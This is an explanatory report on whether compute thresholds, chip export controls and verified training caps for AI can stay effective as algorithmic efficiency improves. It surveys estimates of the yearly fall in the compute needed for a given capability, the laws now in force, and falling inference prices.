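# Whether controls on AI computing power can hold as algorithms become more efficient

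## What compute-based controls are and what they assume

Compute-based controls are laws, export rules and proposed treaties that govern artificial intelligence through the computing power it uses. Developers have made the most capable AI systems by running very large numbers of calculations on specialised chips. Governments can count calculations and chips much more easily than they can measure what a system can do, so several regulate computing power. The European Union and California attach legal duties to AI models whose training passes a set number of operations, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. No states have yet adopted a more ambitious proposal, an international limit on training that other countries could verify. These controls may not last, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed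 for a given capability.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, the developer's computers run large amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Most of this work happens in one long run on broad data, called pre-training. Shorter rounds follow, such as fine-tuning on narrower data or reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its own outputs. Using the finished model takes further computation, called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular model gives a great many answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, puts the cumulative inference compute for widely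 used systems as high as several orders of magnitude above the training compute.

"Compute" refers both to the chips a developer has and to the operations those chips perform. The usual unit for operations is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. One article compares the total compute a task takes to the distance a car travels, and a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. Legal thresholds are based on total operations, while chip export rules are based mainly on chip performance.

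*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, the 10^26 operations in California's law would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. A real run would need more A100s, since chips seldom sustain their top speed, or fewer chips of a newer, faster model. Either way, it would be an industrial project requiring a building, a power supply and a lot of money.

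### Why compute attracts regulators

Compute-based controls are appealing partly because compute can be measured, even before training begins. Developers have to plan large training runs and can estimate the total compute in advance. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure afterwards without seeing how the model works. Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out small firms and university groups without a written exemption.

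Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever controls it can keep others from using it. Chips are physical objects, so a manufacturer can refuse to sell them, a customs officer can stop them at a border, and while one developer is using a chip nobody else can. The other ingredients of AI are much harder to withhold, because any competent reader can use a published training method and text can be copied almost for free.

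The AI chip supply chain also has few alternative suppliers at several stages. Nvidia and a few other American companies design most of the chips that train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from one Dutch firm, ASML. A government with influence over these companies can therefore affect who trains large models.

Compute-based controls assume that a model's capabilities depend substantially on the compute used to train it. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a training run and the model's error in predicting data. As developers increase compute, data and parameters together, the error falls smoothly. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language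 model, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until the model's answers are good enough to pass. The dispute may not matter much to a legislator, because on either account training compute predicts the average error well and particular dangerous skills rather badly.

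### Thresholds, chip denial and verified caps

Discussions of "compute governance" tend to run together three policies that rest on different assumptions.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. It doesn't depend on chips being scarce or limit how many a developer can buy. It does assume that training compute tracks capability, so that the models above the threshold are mostly the ones that deserve attention. The threshold fails when a capable model falls below it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports four ways this can be done, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model already trained, and spending more compute at inference. The last needs no extra training, and the thresholds don't count inference compute. In Ansari's hypothetical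 example, a capability that takes 10^26 operations of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or tries many times. These failures can also go unnoticed, because nobody has to tell the regulator about a model below the threshold.

Chip denial means export controls that keep advanced AI chips, or their use, from a rival. The American controls on China began in October 2022 and restrict chips by performance. Chip denial assumes that the rival lacks substitutes. Possible substitutes include chips made at home, chips smuggled in or rented abroad, larger numbers of weaker chips, and methods that get more out of the chips the rival already has. Chip denial works only if more compute remains an advantage that the rival cannot make up in some other way. It does not require a particular number of operations to correspond to a particular capability.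 Better algorithms can help both sides, because the state denying the chips can use them too. A policy meant to preserve a lead could therefore survive a great deal of algorithmic progress that would defeat a policy meant to keep a specific capability from the rival permanently.

Under a verified cap, states agree to limit training and can check each other's compliance. This assumes that dangerous training requires facilities large enough to find. Ten thousand chips running for a year draw a lot of electricity and leave a trail of purchases. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold, a thousand chips would be enough, and they are easier to hide. A legislature can update an outdated threshold by lowering the number in the statute. The parties to a treaty can lower their limit too, but this won't help unless their inspectors can also find the smaller sites.

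All of these worries arise because a fixed number of training operations produces more capability each year. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields, including gains from better data. It rises with cleaner data, new model designs and better training procedures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, citing earlier estimates, puts the gain at the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. A developer who learns of an improvement, often from a published paper, can apply it to chips it already owns. In a few years, a model trained with 10^26 operations will therefore be more capable than one trained with 10^26 operations now, and people with far smaller budgets will be able to match the capability of today's 10^26-operation models.

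### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they were protecting the model and share safety test results. For models trained on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then the EU had adopted its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ansari lists that threshold as still in force in September 2026. California later defined "frontier model" in SB 53, as set out on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and New York adopted the same wording in its RAISE Act.

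| Instrument | Threshold | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; larger firms also publish a safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 |
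| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report incidents | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government, report security measures and test results | Revoked January 2025 |

Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state was already registering large developers in mid-November. Illinois has enacted a third state law, modeled on California's. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement starts in January 2028, according to DLA Piper (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)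 describes a draft federal bill that would override the state laws.

Federal policy has moved away from counting operations. President Trump's 2026 order on AI cybersecurity sets up a voluntary scheme with no compute figure. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) are to design a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and that the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

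The state laws' revenue test affects how well they will age. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* text reserves the heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California does the same. A small company that used an efficient method to train a very capable model would escape those duties even if it crossed the compute threshold, and would escape the law altogether if it stayed below it. California's legislators anticipated this problem. They wrote in the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. They also told the Department of Technology to review the definitions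 every year.

Compute rules must also specify which training counts toward the total. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original run, and a recital of the EU Act takes a similar view. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training, and that re-measuring is impractical because downstream firms fine-tune the same model repeatedly. Fine-tuning also added little to the total, usually around 1 percent and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. If both figures are right, the choice of counting rule matters less than it seems to, because including fine-tuning would usually raise the total by only about 1 percent, even when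 the improvement is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute.

### The first-filter argument and Hooker's objection

The main defence of legal thresholds and the best-known criticism of them date from 2024, when Executive Order 14110 was still in force and hardly anyone had applied such rules.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an initial filter. A threshold should identify models that may be dangerous, ensure that the regulator knows about them, and oblige developers to look for risks. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards a developer must finally adopt, because compute is only a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for harm. Heim and Koessler grant that capability evaluations and risk estimates are better measures, but a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists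 or know how many users it will have until it is released.

They also thought that efficiency gains weaken the link between a threshold and the risk it stands for, but gradually, and as ordinary technical progress rather than a way of evading the law. This seems too optimistic. Gradual changes compound, and a regulator who misses a capable model is no better off because the developer didn't intend to evade the rules.

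Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds in an essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary, she called the approach "shortsighted" because it ignores what developers can do at inference and assumes a stable relationship between training compute and capability. Cohere's policy primer of July 2024 restates her argument for officials. It says that better data, refinement after pre-training and new architectures all raise capability without a matching rise in compute, and that the harm a model does also depends on where people deploy it and what safety work went into it. Thresholds in other fields, such as low birth weight in medicine, rest on a direct and well-documented relation to harm, but the primer finds no such relation for compute. It also warns that developers would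 have a reason to game a compute threshold. Cohere trains models itself and so had a stake in the rules, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to dismiss it.

The evidence on how closely training compute tracks capability is mixed. The primer points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than several far smaller models, including Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. But parameter count doesn't measure training compute. A small model trained on much more data can use as many operations as a large one, so comparing models by size exaggerates how loosely compute and capability are connected. The small models were also newer, which supports the claim that a fixed threshold becomes outdated but is much weaker evidence that compute was a poor guide among models of the same date. The primer also objects that existing models were unlikely to reach the thresholds, but that has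 quickly become outdated. By July 2026 a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An unchanged threshold may therefore end up covering far more models than its drafters had in mind while missing efficient ones they would have wanted to catch.

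Hooker's point about inference has held up better. Ansari, writing two years later, thinks training compute does not determine capability for the most advanced systems, but still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen. That view is close to Heim and Koessler's original position and not far from Cohere's recommendations, which include thresholds that move and additional measures alongside compute. The remaining dispute is over whether thresholds catch enough of the right models to justify the burden they impose, and for how long.

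The first-filter argument supports only thresholds. A filter can miss some models and still be useful if regulators have other ways of learning about them. Chip denial and verified caps have less room for error. If the purpose is to keep a particular capability from a rival, or to ensure that nobody anywhere trains a certain kind of system, a single miss may defeat that purpose.

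## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The faster the training compute needed for a given capability falls, the sooner compute-based controls begin to fail. The older estimate, that algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, implies that the compute needed falls about 2.5-fold a year. Newer estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and most have error ranges that span a factor of ten or more. Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that much of the gain goes only to developers who train at very large scale, so no single rate may apply to all developers.

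### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Researchers measure the value of a better training method by how much compute it saves. If an old method reaches a certain prediction error with compute C, and a new method reaches the same error with C/f(C), then f(C) is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For example, if f(C) is 4 when C is 10^24 FLOP, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to match a 10^24 FLOP run with the old one.

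Most earlier work treated the gain from a method as a single number, so a method with a gain of 4 would give the same gain to a student with one chip and a company with a hundred thousand. Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function, f(C), because it may vary with the size of the run. If f(C) rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and the student gets less out of it than the company does.

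Effective compute follows directly from this:

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain over a reference method

A developer who uses 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP with method B has an effective compute of 10^24 FLOP if method A would need 10^24 FLOP to reach the same capability. The figure is meaningful only relative to a reference method, just as a price in constant dollars needs a base year.

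Measuring the compute needed for a given capability works badly for distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a stronger model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI explains in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that a distilled model's training run looks very efficient, but only because somebody had already carried out a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not by itself produce a higher one.

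It therefore helps to separate two rates: how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls for followers, and how fast the leading developers would improve if their compute stayed fixed. Catching up may well be faster, because followers know that the target is reachable and can often learn from the leader's outputs.

### Reading the rate off existing models

Most estimates rely on records of models that developers have already trained, because nobody can rerun the history of AI with different budgets. For each model, the researcher needs a release date, a figure for training compute and a measure of capability. Developers often keep the compute figure secret, and benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rarely stay useful long enough to show a trend, because models soon score close to full marks.

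The simpler of the two methods is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and plot their compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to these points gives the rate at which the compute requirement falls. If the least compute used to reach that level was 10^25 FLOP one January and 10^24 FLOP the next, the requirement fell tenfold in a year.

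The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimated how fast the compute needed for a given capability fell for models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index that averages several benchmarks, and calculates a separate rate for each capability level. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, which halves the compute needed every 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, gives a 60-fold fall per year and a halving time of two months. Taking other work into account, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

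Line-fitting makes few assumptions, but each line rests on a handful of models, and one inefficiently trained model can distort it. Ho gives examples of implausible results, including a rate of 30,000-fold a year at one capability level. In another, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies a yearly gain of 5^12, or roughly 240 million-fold. Methods didn't improve that much in a month. More likely, xAI had used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods.

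The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to solve the problem of short-lived tests. They took 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and placed models and benchmarks on a common scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then assumed that

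capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Suppose capability equals k ln(C) + b, where C is compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in ln(C), and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

Compute and methods have improved together for years, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues tried to do so by estimating k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, within families of models that share a training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b, the contribution of better methods, rose by 0.297 a year. Together, these estimates imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell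 by a factor of about 6 a year, or exp(0.297/0.168).

That sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which is based on twelve models from one company. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives twentyfold. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The central estimate rises to ninefold when the calculation follows the most efficient models of each date instead of the most capable.

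### The spread of estimates and the bias objection

The usual starting point in this literature is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), on which Anson Ho was also the lead author. It used a statistical model of hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. It estimated that required compute fell threefold each year, or halved every eight months, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the period. A later recalculation with updated data kept the threefold estimate but gave a wider 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

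Parker Whitfill found that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any given date. If laboratories with better algorithms and data also tend to train larger models, the statistics cannot separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of compute. The resulting error would appear in k in the equation above. An overestimate of k attributes some of the gains from algorithms and data to compute and makes progress look too slow, while an underestimate makes it look too fast.

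So the bias could go either way, but the possible error is large. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, a threefold yearly gain would become about 13 percent a year. Whitfill has since estimated the rate with Snodin and Becker, and also arrived at threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to fortyfold. It is somewhat reassuring that the critic's own estimate is no lower, but the interval is very wide.

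| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Mostly pre-training | 9× | 3× to 40× |
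| Ho and colleagues, lines on a graph | Mostly pre-training | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| MIRI, lines on a graph | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× around an overall guess of 20× |
| Ho, personal best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The last row is one researcher's judgement, published in a newsletter that carries its writers' own views, not Epoch AI's. Ho calls the underlying evidence "pretty shoddy" and reaches the figure by weighing several considerations. Quite different methods all point to rapid progress, and so do individual comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. That works out to a two- to fivefold gain per year. Ho's guess is higher because it also covers post-training, the work developers do on a model after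 the main training run. Judging by the titles on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which runs to September 2026, it still appears to be the latest estimate of the overall rate.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. An essay of February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this figure probably counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the added wiring between them cuts the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in their methods, though they have only made the new chips as productive as the old ones. Counting the new chips as well would count the same gain twice. The essay is by a self-described non-expert in training language models. But the distinction is sound, and it affects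 regulation, because a more productive chip performs more operations in a day without reducing the number of operations a capability needs.

For planning, a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability looks like a reasonable central estimate, and a twofold fall looks like a cautious lower one. The evidence doesn't support more precision.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

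If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs have so much in common. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the savings by building old and new designs and comparing them.

They began with ablations, experiments that take a working model and replace one component with its older equivalent. The base was a Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. For each replacement they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. No single component was worth a factor of two:

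- Normalising the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it improved efficiency by 87%.
- AdamW, a newer procedure for adjusting the parameters, was worth a factor of 1.67 over the older stochastic gradient descent.
- Rotary encoding, a way of marking the order of words, was worth 44% over the original scheme.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula each unit applies to its inputs, was worth 17%.
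- Different schedules for slowing the adjustments during training differed by less than 5%.

The changes also saved less compute in combination than their individual results predicted. Undoing four of them at once should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, but raised it by a factor of 1.33. Moving from the pre-2017 design to a modern Transformer should have reduced compute by a factor of 21.7, but the actual reduction was a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because the parts of a design suit one another. A Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so testing one old part at a time in a modern design exaggerates how bad the part was.

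For advances that were impractical to test at this size, they used other researchers' estimates. Mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each word, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2, better datasets by 3, and better ways of splitting text into units by 1.6. Multiplying the tested and estimated factors together gives about 76. The 2024 paper had found 22,000, about 290 times as much.

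Scale may account for most of that gap. Before the Transformer, the standard network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers ranging from about 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's error to exclude the part that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining error fell smoothly as compute (C) rose, in proportion to C^-0.067 for the LSTM and C^-0.093 for the Transformer.

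The small difference between those exponents makes the Transformer's advantage grow as training runs get larger. At a remaining error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a remaining error of 2.5, which takes larger runs to reach, it needed 29 times as much. The ratio of the exponents is about 1.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies the gap by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. A Transformer without the refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, so those refinements seem to give roughly the same modest gain at any size.

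The other scale-dependent improvement was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into parameters. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The mistake wasted little compute at the small sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but the waste grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it reduced the compute needed for a typical notable model of 2023 by a factor of 3.7.

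They then extended their curves to the compute of such a model, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the change from the LSTM to the Transformer is worth a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, calculated in logarithms because the factors multiply. The 2024 figure is 6.5 times higher than this total, a difference that might come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

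The reconstructed efficiency gain averages 2.1-fold a year over 2012 to 2023, though little of it came from a steady supply of new ideas. The compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, and a laboratory that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards would still have increased its efficiency advantage over the LSTM every year, just by training larger models. The measured rate of progress can therefore depend on which method is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues find that the efficiency of the same series of mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to an ordinary Transformer.

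The Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM does not support the assumption that today's most capable models will soon be cheap to reproduce, because those models are already Transformers. For a very small training run of 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to only a factor of 20. By comparison, cheaper hardware would have provided a factor of about 32 over ten years if it had followed Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips.

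The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP and the headline figures are for a scale about 100,000 times larger. The final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. It ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when the curves were made to match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17-fold to more than 2 million-fold when they were not. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more reliable than the total.

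The result could still be wrong. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve. Ho adds that the pattern might change at sizes nobody has tested. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The next important improvement may not favour large runs as the Transformer did. Still, the experiments show that anyone who applies a single yearly rate to every developer at every scale needs to defend that assumption.

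### Better data and post-training

Scale-dependence also does not easily explain why capabilities kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, when training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is a more convincing explanation and may account for most of the progress people call algorithmic. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, and generate much of it with other models, to suit the tasks they want a model to perform. They also pay heavily for data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

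The contribution of training data is hard to quantify because the usual measure of error depends on the test text, so it can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of text. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In the large comparison they rely on, most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, while the makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Synthetic data adds another difficulty, because published compute figures normally leave out the compute used by the larger model that wrote the text. When Ho tried to divide past progress between data and the models themselves, most of it appeared to come from data, but small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result.

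A reconstruction of GPT-2 gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training that model in 2019. Seven years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible breakdown:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
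- 2.5-fold from using the hardware more fully
- 8-fold from better data

These are guesses made to fit a known total. Still, excluding hardware improvements, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year. That is well below Ho's tenfold, as one would expect at so small a scale if many of the gains appear only in larger runs.

Post-training is even harder to measure, since companies publish almost nothing about how much compute they use for it. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Earlier work estimated that individual post-training techniques were equivalent to increasing training compute between 5-fold and 30-fold. These are one-off gains, though, and calculating a rate requires a series of them, with the date and compute used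 for each. Anthropic has published an estimate of threefold a year for post-training, but called it informal and gave no reasoning.

Indirect evidence suggests that the gains have been large. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose by 14 points a year at the frontier, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The index can't separate the effect of better methods from the effect of using more compute for reinforcement learning or longer answers. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3.

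All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, which developers can train for. If a model does better on tests than on real work, efficiency gains look bigger than they are. Ho lowers the estimate only slightly for this, because recent models seem able to apply much of what they have learned to new tasks.

### The price of running a model

The price of using a finished model has also fallen quickly. This is a separate trend from the fall in training compute, though people sometimes quote the two together. A company can cut its price by accepting a thinner margin, moving to newer chips or training a small model on far more data, and the last of these can raise the training compute. A government can use price to judge how many people can afford to use a capability, but price is poor evidence of how many could train a model that has it.

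In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model used by the price per token. The total matters because reasoning models produce very long outputs, which can be expensive even when the price per token is low. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. The yearly fall was 5.3-fold on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On a software engineering test, the central estimate was 4.7-fold, but it was based on so few models that prices might not have fallen at all.

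To isolate the technical part of the decline, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models with open weights. Any company can host these, so competition should keep the price close to cost. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Adjusting for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs leaves a decline of slightly more than threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data and distillation. The similarity to the 2024 estimate of threefold for pre-training is a coincidence, because that estimate is for training models rather than running them.

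Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated a steeper decline of 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on the graduate-level science benchmark cost about 30 cents a question, using a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman (2026), in the full report, *The plunging price of thought*, dates the trend from 2023, and coarser evidence extends it back to 2021. Prices fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on games and 16-fold to 19-fold on mathematics, so the disagreement with the earlier study is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

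Prices also fall more slowly as a capability ages. The rate is 75-fold a year when models first reach a given score, and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall reflects competition rather than better technique.

Other measures give much lower estimates. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality, much as statisticians do for computers. The adjusted index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Removing benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the index's rate of decline by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original rate. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was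 growing faster than token prices were falling.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as developers made models larger and had them reason for longer.

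## What falling requirements do to a threshold and to a lead

Falling compute requirements affect a fixed threshold differently from a lead over a rival. A short calculation for each shows how much time it provides.

### How long a threshold keeps a capability in view

Suppose a worrying capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the compute needed to reproduce it then falls by a factor of r each year. After t years a developer needs 10^26/r^t. That figure reaches 10^25 when r^t equals 10, so

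t = ln(10)/ln(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (r) | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The relevant rate is how fast compute requirements fall for followers, because a regulator has as much reason to worry about a copy as about the original. A critic who disputed MIRI's method for estimating that rate still forecast that requirements would fall roughly 13-fold over the year to September 2026. Researchers measure these rates on general benchmarks, though, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

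The outcome also depends on how far the threshold sits below the compute that first produced the capability. In this example, Europe's threshold of 10^25 leaves a tenfold margin, which lasts a year if r is 10. California's threshold of 10^26 leaves no margin, so the first follower with slightly better methods falls below it. To keep covering the capability, a legislature would have to lower the threshold repeatedly. After four years at r = 10, the threshold would be 10^22, about what a typical notable model used in 2023, and the law would cover many harmless projects.

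The compute needed to reach modest levels of ability has already fallen sharply. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest model that could score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years. Among all developers, including small ones, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

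### How long a lead lasts

If a rival uses the same methods as the leader but has 1/k as much compute, and effective compute grows by a factor of g a year for both, the rival reaches the leader's present level of effective compute after ln(k)/ln(g) years.

The factor g is the growth in training compute multiplied by the growth in algorithmic efficiency. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. If efficiency triples each year, g is 15, and a rival with a tenth of the compute is about 10 months behind. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, g is 50 and the lag is about 7 months.

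Compute may be growing more slowly now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that compute spending is growing faster at the two leading companies, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency tenfold, the lag would be about nine months.

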